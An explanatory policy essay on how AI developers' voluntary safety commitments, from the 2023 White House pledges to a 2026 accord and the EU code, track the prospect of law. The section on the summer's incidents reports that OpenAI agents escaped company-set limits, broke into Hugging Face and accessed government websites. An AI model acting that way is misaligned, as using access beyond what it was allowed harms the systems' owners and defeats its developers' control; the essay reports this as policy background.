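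## What have AI developers agreed to as the prospect of US law rose and fell?

Pressure on the advertising networks rose and faded over about ten years. AI developers have gone through a similar cycle in little more than three, and they made their main agreements at different points in it.

### A pledge to last until the law arrived

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers look for dangerous behaviour in their models, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it).

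The commitments applied only to future models. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the July version covered models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company well behind the leaders could sign without having to do much. When the second group joined, the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own best model.

The companies also said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. As written, the pledge was a temporary measure while the White House sought legislation.

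A pledge with such a clause costs less if a law is coming soon. Suppose keeping the commitments costs a company 10 units a year. If a law has a 50% chance of arriving each year, the company can expect to pay for about two years, or 20 units in total. If the chance is only 10%, it can expect to pay for about ten years, or 100 units. The law will bring its own costs, but the company will face those whether or not it signed. So when a law becomes less likely, the pledge becomes more expensive to keep, and a company that drops it faces no penalty.

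Some binding rules soon followed. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. The administration also called on Congress to act.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month as the first White House commitments. It is an industry body for safety research and sharing information about risks, both of which the companies had just promised the White House. Amazon and Meta joined later.

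In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries made promises more demanding than any in the 2023 commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that would define what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

Congress was not close to passing a law at the time. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, but little came of this. If the threat of US law were the main reason developers agreed, the Seoul terms should have been weaker than those of 2023. But the companies also had to consider other governments, including the European Union, which was completing its own AI law. It is also easier to promise to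 write a framework than to promise to meet a fixed standard, because under a framework each company decides which risks are intolerable.

### Did the companies keep their 2023 commitments?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 signatories. The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats or reports its models' limitations. They gave each company a point for every indicator it met, judging only by what the company itself had published up to 31 December 2024.

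The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this commitment.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. A company could therefore score low on security because its security is poor or because it kept its measures secret.

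The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, each at least 60%, and companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. Membership may have helped, since companies in the Forum can learn from each other and may not want to look careless to their peers. But the members are mostly very large companies that publish a lot about their models, and the companies most interested in safety were probably the most likely to join. The study can't separate these explanations.

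It also can't show how much difference the commitments made, because it doesn't estimate what the companies would have done without them. It does show that public evidence of compliance was patchy even while the government was pressing for a law. The researchers point out that the White House had not set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

### The threat fades

Donald Trump won the presidential election of November 2024 after promising to repeal Biden's executive order. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to their commitments. Only a handful commented publicly. Inflection said its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected companies to face less federal pressure, and safety and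 compliance to become lower priorities.

Silence doesn't show that a company had abandoned its promises, since the company may only have wanted to avoid an argument with the incoming president. Still, a company that expected the new administration to value the commitments could easily have said yes.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but did not formally undo the voluntary commitments. In July, his administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the plan in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) as applying mainly to the government rather than to private companies. State regulation remained possible, however. PBS reported that the Senate removed a proposed ban on it from a Republican bill after states complained.

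American developers did not make another major joint pledge to their government until September 2026. When the law firm Crowell & Moring looked for precedents, it went back to the 2023 commitments. The gap is consistent with the threat of a law making developers more willing to agree, but a government that wanted no new rules also had less reason to invite companies to the White House to promise restraint.

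### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The revision broke no agreement with rivals. The company said it saw little sense in acting alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition is the reason given in that remark, but a company could give the same reason because a law had become less likely. Suppose a developer would lose 40 by pausing if its rivals carried on, but only 5 if a law made them pause too. If the developer values the pause at 15, it will keep its pledge as long as it thinks such a law is at least 71% likely.

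At an 80% chance of the law, the developer expects a pause to cost 12 and keeps the pledge. If the chance falls to 40%, the expected cost rises to 26 and it drops the pledge. It would also drop the pledge at an 80% chance if faster rivals raised the cost of pausing alone from 40 to 60, since the expected cost would then be 16. In both cases the developer could truthfully say that it dropped the pledge because of its competitors.

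The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic gave up the pledge because of competition rather than the change in federal policy. Anthropic kept the pledge for 13 months after Trump revoked Biden's order. But the company may have been slow to revise its own policy, or may have hoped for a while that Congress would act.

Anthropic's later conduct is more informative, and it suggests that competition was the more direct cause, which the lack of a law left unchecked. By June 2026 Anthropic was supporting a relatively strong safety law in Illinois, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. In September its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, and he then signed the White House accord. If Anthropic had restrained itself only to keep a law away, it would have had no reason to ask for one once the threat had faded. Worry about its rivals would explain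 the request, because a law would bind them too. Anthropic may also have had commercial motives for supporting regulation, but those too would concern its rivals.

### June 2026: a mandatory test becomes voluntary

In the spring of 2026, President Trump briefly seemed as if he might impose testing by executive order. The Next Web reports that a draft order would have required 90 days of testing for new models, but that the White House scrapped it in May. Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June.

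The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

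Semafor reported that developers were lobbying Congress harder within about a day of this outcome, which suggests that they did not mainly want to avoid federal rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted a plan that included mandatory review of models. The companies were worried about a growing patchwork of state laws, and one person familiar with the industry's thinking said the order had not achieved what many of them had hoped for.

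In June, developers responded to the prospect of law mainly by trying to influence which law they would get. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on existing state measures, including the one in Illinois. A company that already had to comply in one state could then reuse that work elsewhere, and its rivals would have to follow the same rules. But many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November elections, and a bill was unlikely to pass that year.

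Developers also had little idea what a federal law would require. King & Spalding, a law firm, describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would give the NSA access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would instead make developers publish risk plans, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Even the voluntary system was unclear. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight of new models was unpredictable (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

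With so many possible requirements, a developer could reasonably wait before building its own testing system. It had less reason to wait before making broad promises, such as to hire an auditor, because these would fit several of the bills.

### The summer's incidents and the calls for rules

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, systems that can carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the limits the company had set and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also tried to access an Australian government site and had accessed the websites of three US federal agencies. On 28 September, it cancelled the release of its latest model because the model had failed internal safety tests. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* connects these incidents with growing concern among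 lawmakers.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging slower AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Amodei, Altman and Musk also sought more government oversight, according to the Associated Press. Two days after the essay, Trump dismissed these calls and described the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax".

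A company risks little by publicly supporting regulation when the president opposes it, and the House had only one week left before its election break. These statements are therefore weak evidence that developers would have welcomed a strict law. OpenAI's cancelled release is stronger evidence of restraint, because the company gave up sales. It did this alone, with no law requiring it, while answering for a series of embarrassing failures.

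Several AI bills were under consideration. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy tried to speed up a separate bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that another Republican, Rand Paul, objected because such a broad rule might affect search engines and medical software.

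### What happened to a safety bill on the day of the accord?

By the morning of 29 September, the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote on his bill would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Later that day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives its main terms:

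- A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards.
- Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place.
- They would report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat.

Warner asked for unanimous consent on the bill, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz objected, which stopped it. Reports that a bill on mandatory safety reviews was blocked on the day of the accord are therefore correct, but the Senate never voted on it.

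Cruz argued that Warner's bill gave the board too much power and didn't address conflicting state laws. He didn't reject regulation altogether, and said he was still working on his own bill about catastrophic risks. His objection made a law less likely before the election but didn't show what the Senate would do afterwards.

### What did six companies agree to?

The White House released the accord later the same day. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, agreed to four steps:

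1. Monitor models during training and use for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive the reports.

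The ban on hacking clearly responds to the summer's incidents. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The table compares the accord with the 2023 commitments.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Outside checks | External tests of models, but nobody to monitor compliance | An auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Relation to law | Apply until regulations cover the same issues | May become law "over time" |
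| Penalties | None | None |

In 2023 the companies signed a text that treated a law as the next step. In 2026 they signed one that treats a law as a possibility. Each text matched the White House's view of regulation at the time, so the wording is better evidence of that view than of what the companies expected.

The accord improves on 2023 by including auditors, but it names no common auditor or testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. A company could choose a lenient auditor and still comply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

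Signing probably required little new work. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised them before. A company could therefore gain from signing even if doing so made a law only slightly less likely or only earned the White House's goodwill. So a small threat of a law, or none, is enough to explain such an agreement.

Some politicians treated the accord as a reason to wait. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson declined to commit to legislation and pointed to the industry's statement of principles, according to Roll Call. Senator Thom Tillis wanted to see which rules companies would impose on themselves and perhaps develop some form of certification. Johnson's response is a sign of private agreement crowding out law. Tillis, however, saw voluntary rules as a way to prepare for a law. But Johnson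 had said two weeks earlier that legislation shouldn't be rushed, so the accord may only have given him another argument for a position he already held.

### Dates for the first steps

The prospect of a law remained after Congress left for the election. Three days after the accord, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control. They may have expected Congress to do little in the following month but much more in the following year. A company with that view would want something to show the new majority.

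The Democrats won both houses in November, and on 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force. The White House then announced deadlines, according to Reuters. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance, a softer promise than the others.

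The election may have prompted these dates, but the accord would have needed a timetable anyway. The president had announced the task force on 4 October and, according to Crowell & Moring, given it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That makes the report due about 1 February 2027, the day after the second deadline. The administration therefore had its own reason to want results by the end of January.

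Neither deadline had passed when the White House announced them. A company can hire an auditor by the end of December and still give the auditor little access, so the terms the auditors work under and their first findings will be better evidence of compliance than the date a contract was signed.

### What can the sequence tell us?

The record seems at first to show that the prospect of a law encourages agreement. Developers signed pledges in 2023, when the White House wanted legislation, and again in 2026, when bills were multiplying and control of Congress was about to change. They made no comparable pledge to the federal government in 2025, when federal policy had turned against regulation.

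But the clearest similarity between the agreements of 2023 and 2026 is that both came at the president's invitation. Companies signed for Biden, who wanted a law, and for Trump, who did not. Governments also organised the meeting that produced the Seoul commitments. Companies may sign because a government asks them to and they want to stay on good terms with it, whatever they expect the legislature to do.

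The incidents of 2026 may also have prompted the agreement and the bills, but they can't explain everything. Altman was asking for mandatory reviews in early June, and two members of the House published a 269-page draft AI bill on 4 June, more than a month before the breach at Hugging Face. Concern about what the models could do in a cyberattack was already growing by then and could have influenced companies and legislators.

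Investors may have mattered as well. The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic was aiming to sell shares to the public as early as November 2026 and had warned investors of possible existential risks to humanity. A company in that position has a reason to hire outside auditors even if it expects no law.

There are also too few agreements to rule out coincidence. Suppose a law looked likely in two years out of four, and developers made agreements in exactly those two years. If the two years with agreements were chosen at random, they would still match perfectly one time in six. The real match is weaker, because developers made their most demanding promises in Seoul, when no US law was close.

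Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026, although they faced the same Congress, bills and public alarm as the companies that did sign. The prospect of law alone cannot explain that difference. Google and Meta signed even though they also have large other businesses, which weakens the possibility that the prospect of law mattered more to companies whose main business is training frontier models.

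The 2024 presidential election offers the best chance of a cleaner test, because it sharply lowered the prospect of federal regulation and no AI incident caused that change. The compliance study's scores stop at the end of 2024, just before Trump took office, so they could serve as a baseline. Researchers could apply the same 30 indicators to 2025 and early 2026, before the summer's break-ins, to see whether companies did less once regulation became less likely. A fall in scores could also be due to competition between developers, which may have grown over the same period. But if scores held steady or rose, it would be hard to argue that companies had been keeping their commitments because of the threat of a federal law.

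## What happens to private standards once an AI law has a date?

American developers could sign the 2026 accord in the hope that Congress would then not regulate them. In Europe that hope had ended in 2024, when the EU adopted its AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, whatever developers did. Most of the leading developers still signed a voluntary code for Europe, which suggests that keeping laws away was not their only reason to agree on standards.

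### What a developer gains by signing the EU code

Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, notes that the Act words these duties broadly and leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models.

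A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will then focus on checking whether the company follows the code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show that it meets them another way, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

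Signing can also affect fines. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider the developer's commitments under the code when it sets the amount.

In an invented example, the code's measures would cost a developer 50. Its own preferred measures would cost 40, but proving that they satisfy the Act would cost another 15, for a total of 55. The developer therefore signs the code. If nobody could yet demand the proof, it would save 10 by not signing.

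### Who signed, and who refused?

Developers were in roughly that second position for a year, because the Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Many signed the Commission's AI code anyway. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the first signatories, and Anthropic also signed.

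Signing early carried little risk, because the AI Office said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put every measure in place, and a company can withdraw at any time. Signatories also sit on a taskforce that discusses with the AI Office how to apply the code, so they may have hoped to influence how its terms are interpreted.

Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Outlook Business reports that it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. An industry association called the burden on developers "disproportionate", according to *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (IPWatchdog, 2025). The US government accused the European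 Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

Meta signed the White House accord a year later, so it did not oppose all joint safety standards. The accord has no penalties, whereas signing the code gives a regulator a detailed list of measures to check. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, signed the code but not the accord. This is hard to explain if firms agree to standards only to avert a law, because Europe already had its law and the United States did not.

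### What changed when enforcement began?

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Two days before the office gained these powers, OpenAI set out how its practices matched the GPAI Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. That shows the company was preparing for enforcement, but not that it had added any safeguards.

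The AI Office used its powers within a month by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security and independent evaluations of models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office, so staying out of contact had become riskier.

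Enforcement did not bring many new signatures, however. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories plus xAI, fewer than the 26 companies that Euronews had counted a year earlier. The large developers that signed at the start were all still listed, and Meta was still absent. A month of enforcement may be too short to judge its effect, and the AI Office can't enforce the rules for models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027.

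### Why the code is only partly voluntary

A developer that refuses to sign the code still has to meet the legal duties behind it. It has less real choice about signing if its other evidence of compliance is weak. A small company with no legal department may find that signing is the only affordable way to comply, while Meta can pay lawyers to defend its own approach.

Signatories also can't control how the AI Office will interpret the code. At a taskforce meeting in July 2026, the office said that signatories could use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Such clauses generally let a developer judge a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available, so a developer could loosen its safeguards after a rival released something dangerous. A company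 that dislikes the office's interpretation can withdraw, but it would then have to satisfy the same office without the code.

Still, the code contains more than the Act requires. The Act treats outside evaluation of a model as optional, but signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. Industry objected that this rule went beyond the Act, but the leading developers, apart from Meta, accepted it. So these developers agreed to more than the law required even though they could no longer avert it. But they didn't write this standard among themselves, and they might not have agreed to it if the alternative had been no regulation.

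### Three American state laws

In the United States, the first laws aimed at frontier developers came from the states. All three laws below require developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce the risks of their models. Most frontier developers had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to do these things.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
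| Timing | Signed September 2025, in effect since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, in effect from January 2027 | Approved by June 2026, annual audits from 2028 |
| Closest existing practice | Published safety frameworks | Published safety frameworks | Published safety frameworks |
| Outside audits | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they use them | Same as California | Required |
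| Reporting of incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Same as California |

CSIS gives January 2027 as the start of California's law, but it took effect a year earlier.

CSIS found that modest bills close to industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. The governor vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. California legislators then added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 but later removed it. New York legislators removed a similar duty from the RAISE Act, along with a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk.

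This finding covers only six state bills, two of which were still pending. It therefore depends mostly on one veto and on the provisions that legislators removed from two other bills. Illinois is a partial exception, because its law kept compulsory audits. Any bill is also likely to lose its most disputed parts before it wins a majority, whether or not industry has a private standard to offer instead.

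CSIS attributes the similarity between laws and company practice to coevolution. The same few companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in the debates in Brussels, California and New York, and legislators copied from each other as well as from the companies. If so, private standards influenced the law, but we can't tell whether they made it weaker, because without the Seoul commitments California might have passed a stricter law or none at all.

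Illinois required audits before companies promised them in the September accord. The law may not have led to the accord, since the summer's break-ins came in between and gave both companies and politicians a reason to want audits. But the law makes signing the accord less of a burden, since some of the early work may carry over to the audits due in 2028.

### Did developers keep their safety frameworks?

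If expected laws crowd out private standards, developers should have weakened their own frameworks between a law's signing and its start. The clearest example is Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause, two months after New York signed the RAISE Act and almost a year before that law took effect. California's law was already in force but did not prevent the change, because developers can revise the frameworks they publish.

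If, as Lyon and Maxwell argue, firms may lose by revealing their strengths to regulators, we would expect this kind of cut. But Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and competition alone may explain the cut. The deleted New York ban would have restrained Anthropic's rivals too. It applied to releasing dangerous models, not to developing them, but it would have reduced the disadvantage of acting alone.

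Anthropic's conduct also changed less than its framework. In April 2026 it limited access to its Mythos model to selected organisations because of the model's ability to find security flaws, though no law required it to do so. A researcher who compared only the texts of frameworks would have recorded a loss of restraint that spring and missed that decision.

By contrast, six developers added to their commitments in September 2026 by promising outside audits, before the New York law took effect and more than a year before the Illinois audits. The record up to December 2026 therefore contains one clear reduction in commitments and one joint expansion, with no sign that developers gave up their frameworks because laws were coming.

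The ratings that CSIS cites each describe a single moment, so they can't show whether companies' safety frameworks shrank as the state laws approached. One found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. In another, the best company scored 34% for its risk management. Companies had plenty of room to improve, but scoring the same frameworks in September 2025, January 2026 and January 2027 would show whether they changed.

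### What federal preemption does to expectations

A state AI law with a set start date may never take effect. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state ones. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but impose similar federal duties.

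Developers might respond very differently to federal preemption depending on whether it replaces a state law with a similar federal one or with nothing. Suppose preparing for an Illinois audit costs 30 if a developer starts now and 45 if it rushes later. The work would also count under a similar federal law, but it would be useless if nothing replaced the state law.

| Chance that the state law survives | Chance of a similar federal law instead | Chance of no law | Average cost of waiting | Best choice |
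|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 36 | Prepare now |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 36 | Prepare now |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 22.5 | Wait |

In the second row, the state law will probably disappear, but the developer prepares as if the law will survive, because it waits only if the duty itself may disappear. Developers in 2026 faced the possibility of both a federal bill that would keep the main state duties and lawsuits that would remove state laws without replacing them. The bill should therefore do little to discourage joint work on audits, but the lawsuits could discourage it a great deal.

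According to Help Net Security, the EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models. But a developer that saw other companies get more time might reasonably wonder whether lobbying for a delay would work better than preparing to comply.

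### Making private standards count under a law

Legislators can reduce the incentive to wait by saying early which private work will count. The EU does this by accepting its code as evidence of compliance. In American law, a similar protection for firms that follow an approved standard is called a safe harbour. The White House's June 2026 order on early access to models has no safe harbour, as BBB National Programs points out, so a developer that cooperates gets no legal protection.

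A law can also give companies credit for work they did before it was required. Article 101 does so in a limited way, since commitments under the code affect the size of a fine. Illinois could go further by accepting a 2027 audit as a company's first compulsory one if it met the state's standard. Credit for a signature alone would reward companies that join and do nothing, as many chemical companies did under Responsible Care.

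Governments can also approve private auditors. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have enacted laws on independent verification organisations, and that the draft Great American AI Act includes the same idea.

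Approval matters because developers usually choose and pay their auditors. Suppose an auditor could earn an extra 10 by overlooking a serious problem, but would lose future business worth 100 if it were caught and the state withdrew its approval. Overlooking the problem would be profitable on average only if the chance of being caught was below 10%. Illinois goes further and makes auditors liable to penalties. CSIS warns that this could deter the independent researchers who now do much of this work, and auditors are already scarce.

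### Holding a penalty in reserve

Governments can also let firms try a voluntary approach and write the consequence of failure into law from the start. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) works out such a scheme for farms that pollute a lake. The regulator can measure pollution in the lake but can't easily tell how much comes from each farm. It sets a target and does nothing if the farms meet it. If they miss it, the regulator pays to find out the farms' costs and imposes a permanent tax on the lake's pollution.

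The tax has to apply to some pollution below the target, or a farm can gain by waiting. Suppose a single farm emits 30 units a year, the target is 20, and cutting 10 units costs 100 a year. If the tax is 20 per unit above the target, the farm can ignore the target for a year and save 100. It then makes the cut every year and never pays any tax.

If the tax instead starts at 19.75 units, a farm that emits 20 pays 5 a year forever. At an interest rate of 5%, those payments are worth 100 today, the same amount the farm saved in the first year. If the tax starts any lower, the farm does better to meet the target at once. In general, to cancel that saving, the tax must start at least r × C / t below the target, where r is the interest rate, C is the yearly cost of meeting the target and t is the tax per unit.

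When there are several farms, this solution has the same two weaknesses as Dawson and Segerson's scheme. Some farms may free-ride on the others, or none may act at all.

Segerson and Wu show that a retroactive tax solves both problems. If the farms miss the target, they also pay for the year they missed it, and the tax can then start exactly at the target. Suppose two such farms share the lake and the target is 40 units, so each should cut 10. A farm that cuts only 9 saves 19, but pollution rises to 41 units and it owes a tax of 20. Its neighbour won't make up the difference, because cutting an eleventh unit would cost 21 and save only 20 in tax. Each farm therefore does its share, and the regulator never has to collect the tax.

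The threat also has to continue after the farms succeed, because farms that could easily reverse their cuts would do so if the threat ended after one good year. The advertising networks' lapse after 2001 looks similar, although their industry also crashed.

For AI, the target could be for every frontier developer to pass an approved audit by a certain date. The government could see which developers had passed and fine only those that hadn't, rather than the whole industry, so no developer could free-ride on another's audit. The scheme would work less well for a goal such as preventing dangerous accidents, because that risk is harder to measure than pollution in a lake, and a careless developer might go years without an accident.

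### Subsidies and procurement instead of threats

Segerson and Wu found that their results also hold if the regulator threatens the farms with subsidy cuts instead of a tax. Rewards may be easier to pass than penalties when legislators oppose regulation. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government contracts for developers with strong safety records, and public awards.

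Government contracts avoid the free-riding that weakens agreements made to avert a law, because only companies that meet the conditions get them. Rewards can also reach foreign developers. Arbel points out that manufacturers in Korea, Japan and China redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives, and suggests a tax credit for customers who buy certified AI systems.

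Tax credits are easier to abuse. Suppose a developer spends 10 on safety and 90 on making its models more capable, and a new credit pays back 20% of safety spending. If the developer spends another 5 on safety, it gets 3 back in total. If it instead relabels 30 of its other research as safety work, it gets 8 back without doing any more for safety. Arbel thinks it would make little sense for companies that already invest heavily in capabilities to devise elaborate schemes to divert such modest sums. But relabelling is simple, so audits of the spending, which Arbel also proposes, would be essential.

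### Does industry end up writing its own duties?

If a law accepts private standards, companies may adopt weak ones so that the law will be weak too. CSIS itself calls the measures that most of these laws share a "minimum common denominator". Yoshua Bengio, a researcher who led part of the work on the EU code, argued for outside evaluators, saying companies should not "grade their own homework".

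The reply is that even a modest law changes what a private standard can do. The law binds companies that never signed anything, and it prevents companies from dropping the whole practice when competition gets harder. Legislators can also tighten an existing duty more easily than they can create one. This reply is fairly strong for the EU, where independent experts wrote the code and the AI Office interprets it and must review it at least every two years.

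It is weaker for California and New York, where the developer largely decides what its framework contains. A company with a vague framework can comply by following it. Legislators could set minimum requirements for the contents, or let the state reject a framework that is too weak. But developers would probably resist such rules, as they resisted the compulsory audits that both states removed from their bills.
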